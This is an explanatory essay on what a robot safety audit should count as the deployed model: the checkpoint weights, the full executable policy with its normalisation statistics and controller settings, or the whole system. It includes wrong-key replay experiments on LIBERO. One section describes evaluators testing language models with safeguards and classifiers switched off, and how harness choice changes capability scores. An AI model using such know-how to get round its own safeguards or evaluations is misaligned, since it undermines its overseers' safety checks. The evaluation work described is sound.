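# What counts as the deployed model in a robot safety audit: the saved weights and what actually runs

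## From a saved checkpoint to a moving robot

A robot safety audit ends with a statement that a named item met stated requirements. When a learned model controls the robot, the item named is often a checkpoint, the file or files that store the model's weights at one point in training. Weights are the numbers, often several billion, that training adjusts. They strongly affect how the robot moves, but other software affects it too. Two robots can load the same weights, receive the same camera image and instruction, and still move their arms different distances because their software converts the model's output into centimetres differently. If an auditor tests one of these robots and approves "the model", it is unclear whether the approval covers the other.

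*Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) describes a common workflow in which a team downloads a checkpoint and clears it for evaluation once its hash, the prompt template and the benchmark match a version that someone has already tested. A hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. Comparing hashes reliably shows whether two files are identical, but not whether two robots with identical files will do the same thing. To see why, one has to follow a command from the file to the motor.

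### What the checkpoint holds

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, an open VLA model that much later work uses, has seven billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Its image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network converts those lists into the format its language model (Llama 2) takes, and the language model produces the output.

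That output is seven numbers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduces a modified version called OpenVLA-OFT, describes them as a relative change in the pose of the robot's hand: how far to shift it, how far to turn it, and what to do with the gripper. A language model emits tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA's developers had to represent movements as tokens. For each of the seven numbers, they divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the actions in the training data into 256 equal steps, and assigned the steps to the 256 least used entries in the vocabulary. Converting a token back into a physical movement therefore requires those two percentiles.

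The weights file may not contain the normalization statistics. According to *Normalization statistics*, a documentation page for the openpi software of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the company computes these statistics over the training data and stores them alongside the checkpoint. Because they are stored separately, they can go missing. In *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user wanted to run the company's π0.5 base model outside LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library. The user listed the release's four files (weights, configuration, preprocessing and postprocessing), could not find the statistics in any of them, and asked whether statistics from a fine-tuned version would do instead.

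*pi05 base pytorch*, another copy of the base model on the same site, had the same problem, and its uploader did make the substitution, taking the statistics from a different checkpoint so that the model would run at all. The uploader warned that the resulting score does not measure what the original checkpoint can do. Both reports are informal, and both concern a base model, which people normally fine-tune before they use it. Still, in the second case someone other than the developer chose how large the model's movements would be, without altering the weights.

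*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a longer list of what a team should hand over with the weights, including the configuration of the robot and its controller, the calibration and timing information, the conditions under which the combination was validated, and how the robot behaves when a required input is unavailable.

### One control step

Suppose a robot arm is told to put a bowl on a plate. Three parties have usually helped determine its settings: the developer that trained the model's weights, the integrator that installed them on this arm, and the operator that runs the arm day to day. The table shows how they typically divide the work for an openly released model. A firm that builds both the model and the robot does most of this work itself.

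| Setting | Who usually sets it | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Integrator | Calibration files on the robot |
| Image size and crop | Developer | Preprocessing configuration or serving code |
| Wording of the task | Operator | Typed in at run time |
| Instruction template | Developer | Serving code |
| Weights | Developer, or whoever fine-tuned the model | Checkpoint |
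| Hardware and numerical precision | Integrator | Serving code and start-up options |
| Normalisation statistics | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model | A file beside the checkpoint |
| Choice among several sets of statistics | Integrator | Configuration file or start-up option |
| Gripper and coordinate conventions | Developer and robot maker, with the integrator matching the two | Serving code and controller settings |
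| Number of actions per prediction | Developer | Model configuration |
| Number of actions carried out before a new prediction | Integrator | Serving code |
| Speed and force limits | Robot maker and integrator | Low-level controller |

The step begins with a camera image. The serving code (the software that loads the weights, prepares inputs, runs the model and passes on its outputs) shrinks the image to the model's input size, which is 224 by 224 pixels for OpenVLA. The code may also trim the edges. While building *vla-eval*, a tool for running many VLA models on many benchmarks, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that OpenVLA takes a central crop of each image at test time, which the OpenVLA paper does not document. An integrator who worked from the paper alone would leave the crop out. The order of the cameras and of the colour channels also has to match the order used in training,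 as *Physical AI* points out.

The serving code next wraps the operator's instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", in a fixed question of the form "What action should the robot take to...?" In the OpenVLA server that Choi and colleagues print, this template is a line of code. Many models also take the robot's readings of its joints or its hand position, which the serving code must fetch from the right source and scale.

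The inference engine, the part of the serving code that carries out the model's arithmetic, then runs the model, either on the robot or on a separate machine. *Running openpi models remotely*, another page of the openpi documentation, gives a command that starts the model on a separate machine. One word in that command (DROID, ALOHA or LIBERO) selects the checkpoint to load. The integrator also picks the numerical precision, and may use quantisation, which stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory or time.

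What comes out is a normalised action, a set of numbers on a standard scale with no physical unit. A function called the unnormaliser converts them. In the form that Tai analyses, it needs two statistics for each dimension of the movement, the 1st percentile q01 and the 99th percentile q99 of the actions in some dataset, and computes

physical action = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

where z is the normalised action. Suppose that z is 0.75 for sideways movement. With statistics from a dataset whose movements ran from −1 cm to +1 cm, the arm receives a command to move 0.5 cm. With statistics from a dataset that ran from −2 cm to +4 cm, the same 0.75 becomes 2.5 cm. (The figures are invented, the arithmetic is not.) A label, the metadata key, selects which dataset's statistics the unnormaliser uses. Tai notes that people can easily copy the key from a neighbouring dataset or checkpoint, and that the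 model's own output looks exactly the same when they do.

The gripper's value often skips this conversion, and the integrator then has to know whether a high value opens or closes the fingers. The other six numbers may describe a displacement from where the hand is now, or a target position measured from the robot's base. Choi and colleagues observe that both are valid vectors of seven numbers and that nobody can tell from the data alone which one a model uses. Someone has to write the convention down or find it in the code.

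The original OpenVLA produces one action per call. Most newer models predict a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, because calls are too slow to make one for every action. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) put the control period for contact-rich manipulation at about 33 milliseconds. The four chunk-producing models they timed needed 117 to 396 milliseconds per call on a powerful desktop graphics card, and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on a computer small enough to fit on board a robot. With 8 to 16 actions in a chunk, the arm has actions to carry out while the model computes the next chunk.

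The integrator then must choose the execution horizon, which is how many actions of a chunk the robot carries out before it uses a new prediction. A long horizon saves computing time but makes the arm slow to respond if the bowl slides. The integrator also decides whether the arm should stand still during each call or keep moving through the old chunk. If it keeps moving, the next chunk is based on an image that is already out of date. *Physical AI* gives an example in which a 100-millisecond call spans five commands at 50 commands a second.

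The low-level controller is the last step, and it turns each command into signals for the motors. It may change the command by capping the speed, limiting how abruptly the command changes, computing joint angles that only approximate the requested position, or applying a safety filter that overrides it. *Physical AI* therefore recommends that teams record both the command the model's software requested and the one the controller applied. An auditor who has only the first record may blame the model for something the controller did. Crediting the model for the controller's corrections is perhaps worse, because a filter that overrides bad commands can make a poor model look safe, and the next installation may not have the filter.

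### From one specimen to many copies

An auditor tests one particular setup rather than the model in general. That setup is one arm at one workbench, with one copy of the weights, one version of the serving code and whatever settings the integrator left in place. After a few hundred trials, the auditor can state a finding about that setup, but few people would pay for an audit that covered nothing else. The manufacturer wants the finding to cover the other arms it ships, and the same arm after next month's software update. A buyer wants to know whether it covers the arm on offer.

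Applying the finding from the tested robot to its copies requires a rule for when two deployments count as the same model. A loose rule extends the finding to robots that move differently from the tested one. Under a strict rule, replacing a graphics card may void the finding, and keeping it current soon becomes impractical. The test results cannot determine how strict the rule should be because they describe only the tested robot.

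There are four main candidates for what counts as the deployed model. The simplest is the weights alone, so every deployment that loads the same checkpoint runs the same model. A stricter candidate is the executable policy, which is the weights plus every setting that determines the physical action sent to the robot. An auditor could instead go by observed behaviour and treat two deployments as the same when they act alike on an agreed set of tests. Or the auditor could approve only the whole controlled system, including the robot's body, controller, safeguards and the place where it works, and never the model on its own.

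These rules give different answers for the two robots that share a weights file. The robots run the same model if we compare their weights, but different models if we compare their executable policies, since one moves 0.5 cm where the other moves 2.5 cm. If we compare their behaviour, the answer depends on the tests. Both robots would pass a test that only requires the hand to move toward the bowl, but a grasping test would probably distinguish them. An auditor who certifies whole systems would have to examine the second robot's controller and workplace before saying anything about it.

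### LIBERO and what a success rate measures

Much of the evidence on how far such settings matter comes from a single simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, or how a robot that learns tasks one after another keeps and reuses what it learned earlier. It contains 130 tasks for a simulated arm, with written instructions generated from descriptions of everyday human activity. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing at a time, either where the objects are (Spatial), which objects there are (Object), or what the robot should do with them (Goal). The remaining hundred tasks mix all of these, and ten long, multi-step tasks among them form their own suite, usually called Long. The researchers supply 50 demonstrations per task, recorded by people steering the arm by hand.

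Work on VLA models has mostly dropped the lifelong-learning part and kept the forty tasks of Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Choi and colleagues ran each task 50 times for each of six published models, or 2,000 runs per model. Five of the six succeeded in about 95 to 98 per cent of runs, and the original OpenVLA in 76 per cent. Because those five models score so high, a setting that breaks something causes an obvious drop. However, the published evidence is narrow. Choi and colleagues also collected published results for more than 500 models across 17 benchmarks, and 81 per cent had results on only one.

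The task success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. In LIBERO, a program decides this by checking the state of the simulated scene. Each task has a goal made of simple conditions, such as On(A, B) for one object resting on another or Open(X) for an open drawer, and the run ends in success as soon as all of them hold. The conditions do not cover force, speed, collisions or people. A run can therefore succeed even if the arm sweeps a jug off the table before setting the bowl on the plate, provided the jug is not part of the goal. Stopping a centimetre short of the plate counts as a failure, even though it harms nobody. Choi and colleagues list safety among the things their tool does not yet measure, and Tai, whose experiments replay recorded movements in LIBERO, states that the results do not certify the safety of real hardware.

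Simulated tests also differ from real ones in timing. Jung and colleagues point out that the clock in an ordinary simulated test stops while the model computes, whereas a real bowl would keep sliding. A model can therefore score high on LIBERO despite a delay that would impair its performance on a real arm, unless the experimenters add that delay to the simulation.

A success rate is better for judging whether two deployments behave the same way than for judging how dangerous they are. If changing one setting while keeping the same weights drops success from nearly every run to almost none, the two deployments clearly behave differently, and a finding about one should not be applied to the other without further argument. The drop doesn't measure how much more dangerous the second deployment is. Equal success rates are weaker evidence of similar behavior than they seem, because two arms can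 both leave the bowl on the plate after taking very different paths, one of them through the space where a person's hand might be.

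## The case for identifying the model with its weights

Training changes a model's weights and leaves the rest of the robot alone. Training OpenVLA, for example, did not change the cameras, the serving code or the motor controllers, so whatever the model learned, good or bad, went into its weights. Suppose an auditor finds that an arm reaches for a cup while a person's hand is still on it. If this behavior came from training, every robot that loads the same checkpoint probably shares it, whatever its settings. The auditor has to warn the owners of those robots, and the quickest way to find them is to ask who runs these weights.

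The best reason to treat the weights as the deployed model is that a defect from training can affect every robot that runs them. If auditors defined the model more narrowly, for example as one robot arm with one set of start-up options, such a defect would look like one owner's problem.

### Hashes and signatures

The weights are also easy to identify. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. An auditor can therefore tell whether two deployments use the same weights file by checking whether the hashes match. At two bytes each, OpenVLA's seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in roughly a minute. Comparing two deployments by their behavior takes far longer. Choi and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated trials for each model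 they tested, and a success rate from that many trials still has a margin of error.

A hash alone does not establish where a file came from, because someone who can replace the weights on a download page can also replace the hash next to them. Model signing addresses this problem. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops software for it, on the grounds that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. This is normal for openly released robot models.

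To sign a model, the publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that this manifest gives each file's path and hash. It is simpler than a manifest that lists all the files, versions and settings in a deployment, as some can. The publisher then signs the list with a private key, a secret number only the publisher holds. A downloader recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and uses the matching public key to confirm that the publisher signed exactly that list. The documentation for the software package *model-signing 1.1.1* adds that publishers can sign with certificates or with a hardware device that holds the key.

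OpenSSF designed its model-signing format to treat weights, configuration files, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and datasets as a single unit. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the model. If an integrator replaces any file the signature covers, the new file's hash will not match the recorded one.

A valid signature therefore shows who signed a set of files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that the signer tested the files or that a particular robot has loaded them. To confirm what a robot has loaded, an auditor would need something like a hardware-signed attestation. The signature also does not cover settings that are not in the files. The format has an optional annotations section that could later hold settings, but OpenSSF lists support for it as still to come.

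Hashes can also differ between files that an auditor would want to treat as the same model. If someone saves the same seven billion weights in another file format, the hash changes, even though the robot may move exactly as before. This is mostly a nuisance, because a technician can load both files and compare the weights directly.

### Wrong settings as faults

The obvious objection is that the two arms load the same weights, yet one moves 0.5 cm and the other 2.5 cm. Someone who identifies the model with its weights can answer that both arms run the same model and the second is set up wrongly, just as a thermometer read in the wrong unit is still the same thermometer. Engineers mostly talk this way already. Those who work with OpenVLA regard a copy without the central crop as OpenVLA with a step missing, and people who try to reproduce published robot scores treat such mismatches as bugs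 to fix.

A setting can be called wrong only against a standard, usually a reference implementation, which is a version of the serving code and its settings that the developer designates as correct. An auditor could test the weights in the reference implementation, list their hash in the certificate, and require every integrator to match the reference as a condition of the certificate. The developer would then be responsible for what the model learned and the integrator for errors such as choosing the wrong dataset's statistics, which is how most people would divide responsibility.

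For some models, though, no reference exists. The π0.5 release contained no reference normalisation statistics, so neither the user who searched for them there nor the uploader who borrowed them from another checkpoint could have been at fault by the developer's standard. The omission is easy to excuse in base models, since whoever fine-tunes them computes new statistics.

Many settings have no correct value, which is a harder problem for the weights view. One integrator may lower the execution horizon from 16 actions to 8 so that the arm reacts sooner, while another leaves it at 16 to save computing time. Neither has made a mistake, even if the developer recommends a value, because departing from a recommendation is not a fault in the way that a reversed gripper is. Yet the two arms will respond differently when the bowl slides. A defender of the weights view can only argue that this difference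 does not matter to the audit, and somebody would have to test that claim.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Companies that host language models serve the same weights to many customers with different filters and instructions, and cannot test every combination. So they test the model without its safeguards and treat the result as an upper limit on what any version with safeguards can do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is open to the general public and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure what the model can do, and Fable to measure what an ordinary user gets. It found that Mythos falls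 short of its CB-2 threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding also covers Fable, because stronger safeguards would not enable the model to do a task it cannot do with weaker ones.

A little notation makes the assumption visible. Let s(w, c) be how well weights w perform a harmful task in configuration c. If c′ is the same configuration with an added filter that can only block outputs, then

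s(w, c′) ≤ s(w, c)

and a single test in c covers every c′ that anyone can make by adding filters.

Other evaluators also test models with safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its tests on challenging prompts without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's capabilities without OpenAI's production classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers off. AISI has also run GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with them disabled.

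This practice fits the weights view well because it generalizes from one test to many deployments, which have the weights in common.

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, which complicates this case. Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and no setting turns that off. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the scores in several of its biological tests, so it took some results from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the harmlessness safeguards. That snapshot has different weights and so a different hash. Anthropic calls it representative, which is probably right, but applying its results to another checkpoint relies on engineers' judgement, which a strict rule of hash identity would not allow. Anthropic also describes Mythos as having "no safeguards" in one passage and "more permissive safeguards" in another. The difference matters because if a filter stayed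 on during a test, the score may understate what the weights can do.

Helpful-only versions don't always score higher. In OpenAI's test on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. In another test, on whether bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version scored 0.42. These gaps are small and may be noise. Still, OpenAI was sensible to report the higher score for the protein test, since nobody could have known beforehand which version would do better.

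### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

The inequality holds only for changes that take something away, and many configuration changes don't. The clearest evidence comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize published two best scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

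The difference was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that earlier work stays available. Neither feature is a safeguard. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

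The other settings in ARC Prize's results are just as much of a problem for anyone who hopes to test only once. In the Standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from "none" to "low" halved the score, from 35.2 to 17.5 per cent, while raising it to the maximum brought the score to 62.7 per cent. In the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made little difference, with every score between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. The effect of reasoning effort therefore depended on the harness, and an evaluator who had studied it in the Standard harness would have learned almost nothing about its effect in the Provider Adapter.

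The headline of TNW's news article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, since a harness cannot play the games by itself. But TNW also admits a mistake that shows why the distinction matters. Its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without noting that the two figures came from different harnesses. OpenAI had found much the same effect with Sol in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies the two settings as retained reasoning and compaction.

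ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but an evaluator could make the same error with a dangerous skill. With every classifier off and only the Standard harness available, the evaluator would report 62.7 per cent as the limit of what Astra can do. AISI seems well aware of this. After testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, without the public version's guardrails, it stressed that the results showed the model's minimum capabilities, not their upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

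Someone who identifies the model with its weights can accept all of this. On their account Astra's weights could reach 99.9 per cent all along, and the Standard harness hid it. We can write the true limit as the best that the weights do in any configuration:

B(w) = the maximum of s(w, c) over all configurations c

B depends only on the weights, so it makes sense to speak of a limit that belongs to the weights. But B is hard to measure. Each test yields one value of s, which shows that B is at least that high, whereas a safety claim requires that B be no higher than some level. To support such a claim, the tester has to argue that the tested configuration comes close to the best possible one. That argument is about harnesses rather than weights, and it no longer holds once somebody writes a better harness.

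### Why the limit does not carry over to accidents

Part of the argument also holds for robots. Suppose an auditor worries that someone will order a robot arm to hit a person, and the robot has a filter that rejects such orders. The auditor can switch the filter off and give the order with a dummy in the person's place. If the arm cannot find and reach the dummy, it will not be able to with the filter on either. The result then applies to every similar arm that runs these weights, subject to the same doubt about better configurations.

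Accidents are different because they take no skill. A low score is reassuring about weapons because a person who wants to build one with a language model needs the model to be good at something difficult. But a robot can injure someone even when a very capable model produces the right output, if the software that runs after the model handles that output wrongly.

If the model's output z lies between 0 and 1, the unnormaliser produces a physical action between the statistics q01 and q99, whatever the weights are. The weights determine where in that range a movement falls, but the statistics set the ends of the range. If the statistics run from −1 cm to +1 cm, no model can command a sideways movement of more than 1 cm in one step, but if they run from −2 cm to +4 cm, the command can reach 4 cm. No amount of testing the weights with the first set of statistics would therefore establish a limit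 on how far the arm can move with the second.

In a language-model laboratory, a classifier that runs after the model can only remove outputs. A robot's unnormaliser also runs after the model, but it can turn a small, safe movement into a large one. A wrong gripper convention is just as bad. If the model outputs the correct value for keeping hold of a pan of hot oil, but that value means "open" on this arm, the arm will drop the pan, and a better model wouldn't prevent it.

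To limit misuse, a tester needs the configuration in which the model works best, and the developer has a strong commercial reason to have searched for it already. Developers have less commercial reason to look for the configuration in which the robot does most harm, which is the one a tester needs to limit accidents. That configuration could involve any combination of setup mistakes, and the number of combinations grows quickly. To use invented but modest figures, ten metadata keys, two gripper conventions, two coordinate conventions and three camera orders give 120 combinations. At 2,000 trials each, testing them all would take 240,000 trials per checkpoint.

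Speed and force limits in the low-level controller restrict which accidents can happen, regardless of the weights or the metadata key. But these limits are part of the robot rather than the model, so a certificate that relies on them has to name the controller.

### Shipping the statistics with the weights

If so much depends on the normalisation statistics, the natural fix is to hash them too. The developer would store the statistics, the image-processing steps and the gripper convention in files beside the weights, then sign the whole folder. Current practice is close to this, since Physical Intelligence already keeps its statistics beside the checkpoint and OpenSSF's format accepts such files without changes.

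Signing the folder would help an auditor detect replaced files. If the π0.5 developer had shipped a signed statistics file and an uploader had then replaced it with one from another checkpoint, an auditor could see in about a minute that the weights still matched the developer's list and the statistics did not. But signing does not supply files that were never in the package. The user who searched four files for the missing statistics would have found the same four files with a valid signature on them. An auditor should also install the package on a clean machine, run it with nothing else, and note anything that the software has to fetch or the installer has to guess.

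Strictly speaking, the repaired position is no longer the original one, because two packages with the same weights and different statistics now count as two models. It keeps most of the original's appeal, though, because one developer can still finish, hash and sign a package before knowing which robot will run it.

The signature does not cover the settings an integrator chooses. If a package holds statistics for several datasets, two integrators can install the same signed package and choose different metadata keys. Every hash will match on both arms, but the arms will move different distances. A developer can prevent this by shipping only one set of statistics per package, so that integrators don't have to choose a key. The execution horizon and numerical precision are harder to fix in advance, because integrators have good reasons to change them.

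The developer can control only part of the serving code. A configuration file may specify a central crop, but the program that performs the crop often comes from a library that the integrator installs separately, and two versions of the library can handle the same setting differently. The developer can also ship the program in a container, which bundles software with most of what it needs to run, and hash the container. But the inference engine inside will still run on whatever graphics card and driver the integrator has.

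The controller stays outside the package because the developer has never seen it. The developer cannot record the speed limit of an arm that a factory will buy next year, or the angle at which a technician will bolt the camera to the bench.

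## The case for the executable policy

Tai argues that auditors should treat the executable policy as the deployed model, because an auditor who checks only the weights can approve the wrong thing. The executable policy is every step between the camera image and the motor command, taken together. An auditor can write down all of these steps once the arm is at work, because by then somebody has set its speed limit and bolted its camera to the bench.

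### When two deployments are the same

Tai divides an executable policy into five parts:

- the learned model, f
- the processor that prepares the images and the instruction, I
- the representation in which the model's actions come out, Z
- the unnormaliser that the metadata key selects, U
- the controller conventions, C, which include the meaning of the gripper value, the control rate and the way the robot works through an action chunk.

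In each control step, the model produces a normalised action z from f(I(h)), and the robot receives

physical action = C(U(z))

Here h is the history, everything the robot has observed so far, including the camera images, the instruction and its joint readings. Many models choose their output partly at random, so one history can lead to several actions, each with some probability.

Tai defines two deployments as executable-equivalent if they give every physical action the same probability after every possible history. He describes this as stricter than comparing checkpoints, and it usually is, but it is looser in one respect because the definition doesn't mention weights. Suppose a model's last step is a multiplication and an addition, and a developer folds the unnormaliser's multiplication and addition into it. The weights and their hash change, but the robot moves as it did before. Tai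 can therefore call this the same model, although anyone who identifies the model with its weights has to call it a new one.

The definition also requires more than matching behaviour on an agreed set of tests, because it covers histories that nobody will ever test. An auditor can prove that two deployments are different by finding one history after which they act differently, but has to compare their parts to show that they are the same, because no number of matching trials can prove it.

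Equal checkpoints do not guarantee that two deployments are equivalent. Suppose two deployments have the same model, processor, representation and controller conventions, but different metadata keys. For simplicity, suppose also that the model is deterministic, so both deployments produce the same output z from the same history. If their unnormalisers turn that z into different physical actions, the deployments act differently after that history and are not equivalent.

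The argument holds only if the controller does not erase the difference, a condition Tai states separately. If a controller caps every movement at 0.3, and one deployment commands 0.40 and the other 0.46, the arm moves 0.3 either way. But the two deployments only have to differ for one output that the model can produce, and a cap that hides the difference for large movements will not hide it for small ones.

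Tai himself calls the result simple, and a defender of the weights view would readily accept it. The two sides disagree about what an auditor should do about it.

### How far a wrong key moves an action

For the kind of unnormaliser that OpenVLA uses, Tai can calculate the effect of a wrong key exactly. Write R for the width of a range, q99 − q01. With the intended key, the arm receives

q01 (intended) + z × R (intended)

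With a substituted key, it receives

q01 (substituted) + z × R (substituted)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the displacement:

displacement = [q01 (substituted) − q01 (intended)] + z × [R (substituted) − R (intended)]

The first bracket is a constant shift. The second stretches or shrinks the movement, and its effect depends on z.

Suppose the intended range for one dimension is −0.5 to 0.5 and the substituted range is −0.8 to 0.6. The lower ends differ by −0.3 and the widths by 0.4, so the displacement is −0.3 + 0.4z.

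| Model output z | Intended action | Action with the wrong key | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A technician who tests the arm with one movement near z = 0.75 will find nothing wrong. The middle row may be the most troublesome. An output of 0.5 should keep the hand still in this dimension, but with the wrong key the hand moves by −0.1. OpenVLA's actions are relative to the hand's current position, so the errors add up, and after 20 such steps the hand has moved by −2.

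Tai's formula assumes that z runs from 0 to 1. OpenVLA's published code uses a different scale. In *modeling_prismatic.py*, the file that turns OpenVLA's tokens into movements, normalised actions run from −1 to 1, and the unnormaliser computes

physical action = 0.5 × (z + 1) × (q99 − q01) + q01

On that scale, the displacement is easier to write with the midpoint of each range, M, and half its width, H:

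displacement = [M (substituted) − M (intended)] + z × [H (substituted) − H (intended)]

In the example, the error is −0.1 + 0.2z, which is zero at z = 0.5 and −0.20 at z = −0.5. These two values of z represent the same physical movements as before, under new labels. Putting OpenVLA's outputs directly into Tai's version gives wrong answers. For an output of 0, which here means "stay still", his version gives a displacement of −0.3, but the true displacement is −0.1.

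The slip probably doesn't affect Tai's experiments. He starts from recorded movements, normalises them with one set of statistics and converts them back with another. The scale cancels out as long as both conversions use the same one. But the slip does weaken one of his checks. Tai reports that his displacement formula agrees with an "OpenVLA-style" unnormaliser to within about 0.00000006. The unnormaliser he writes down for that check has the 0-to-1 form, so the agreement confirms his algebra but is little evidence about OpenVLA's code.

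### The ExecSpec verifier

The formula contains no weights and no images, so an auditor can apply it before the model runs. Tai's procedure for doing so, ExecSpec, needs the intended statistics, the statistics actually installed, and a set of recorded movements to try them on. It has five steps:

1. Normalise the recorded movements with the intended statistics.
2. Convert the results back into physical actions twice, once with each set of statistics.
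3. For each movement, measure the distance between the two physical actions.
4. Report the average distance, its spread, and the share of movements above chosen thresholds.
5. Report whether the two records disagree about which dimensions to convert, whether the gripper value changed, and which dimensions moved most.

Tai's displacement certificate measures how far a change of key moves physical actions. It does not imply approval. Because it averages over hundreds of movements, it catches an error that a single spot check at z = 0.75 would miss. But if nearly all the recordings fall near the point where the two conversions agree, the average will be small even if rarer movements go badly wrong.

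The distance in step 3 also combines shifts and turns of the hand into one number on a normalised scale. A reader can't convert an average of 0.2 into centimetres, so the breakdown by dimension in step 5 matters.

OpenVLA's code already has a simpler safeguard. The program stops if a checkpoint has statistics for several datasets and the integrator doesn't provide a key to select one, or if the key isn't on the checkpoint's list. It accepts any key on the list, including the wrong one, and ExecSpec could fill that gap. If a checkpoint has statistics for only one dataset, the integrator has nothing to choose, so the error would occur only if somebody copied in the wrong statistics.

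ExecSpec also needs someone to supply the intended statistics. The π0.5 base model's release contained none, so an auditor would have nothing to compare the installed statistics with.

### Replaying demonstrations with the wrong key

To test whether such displacements matter, Tai took 30 recorded demonstrations from each of the four LIBERO suites. He normalised each demonstration with the intended key, converted it back with another key, and ran the result on the simulated arm from the recorded starting position. The test used no model and only the key changed, so any change in the outcome came from the key.

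Tai took the substitute keys from related LIBERO datasets because someone could plausibly introduce one by copying a file from a neighbouring project. He kept only the demonstrations that succeeded with the intended key, which left 28 for Goal, 26 for Spatial, 28 for Object and 23 for Long.

| Suite | Substituted key | Average displacement | Successes with intended key | Successes with substituted key |
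|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | SPATIAL-V2 | 0.151 | 28/28 | 8/28 |
| Goal | LONG-V2 | 0.202 | 28/28 | 2/28 |
| Goal | MIXED-ALL | 0.132 | 28/28 | 5/28 |
| Spatial | GOAL-B | 0.179 | 26/26 | 4/26 |
| Spatial | LONG-V2 | 0.173 | 26/26 | 0/26 |
| Spatial | MIXED-ALL | 0.114 | 26/26 | 3/26 |
| Object | GOAL-B | 0.264 | 28/28 | 0/28 |
| Object | SPATIAL-V2 | 0.158 | 28/28 | 0/28 |
| Object | LONG-V2 | 0.179 | 28/28 | 0/28 |
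| Object | MIXED-ALL | 0.147 | 28/28 | 0/28 |
| Long | GOAL-B | 0.197 | 23/23 | 0/23 |
| Long | SPATIAL-V2 | 0.159 | 23/23 | 0/23 |
| Long | MIXED-ALL | 0.136 | 23/23 | 1/23 |

Across all thirteen substitutions, 23 of 343 replays succeeded. The samples are small, and Tai's confidence interval for a result of 0 out of 28 reaches 12 per cent, but chance can't reasonably explain how poorly the wrong keys performed.

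He also blended the two sets of statistics, moving from the intended set to the substituted one in four equal steps. On Goal with LONG-V2, successes went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and 2. On Spatial with the same key, they went from 26 to 9, 1, 0 and 0. Successes fell least on Goal with SPATIAL-V2, from 28 to 22, 18, 13 and 8. They can rise again, as they did from 0 to 2 in the first series, because a slightly larger error can happen to send the gripper back to a spot where it catches the object.

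Several controls rule out more mundane explanations for the failures. When Tai ran the substitution with the intended key in place of itself, all 28 Goal replays succeeded. Switching off a filter that removes idle frames left the final Goal results unchanged. The gripper value was the same under every plausible key, so the failures did not come from a gripper opening when it should have closed. Replaying the original recordings without any conversion succeeded in 27 of 30 Goal demonstrations, close to the 28 that succeeded after normalising and converting back with the right key. Replays using two deliberately scrambled sets of statistics, with average displacements of 0.305 and 0.607, succeeded in 1 and 0 of 28 cases respectively.

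Tai selected demonstrations that had already succeeded on replay. If those successes were partly luck, some would fail the second time regardless of the key. The self-substitution control addresses this concern for Goal, since all 28 succeeded again. Because of the selection, 28/28 should not be read as a measured success rate. On Long, 7 of the 30 demonstrations failed even with the right key.

### What a replay cannot tell

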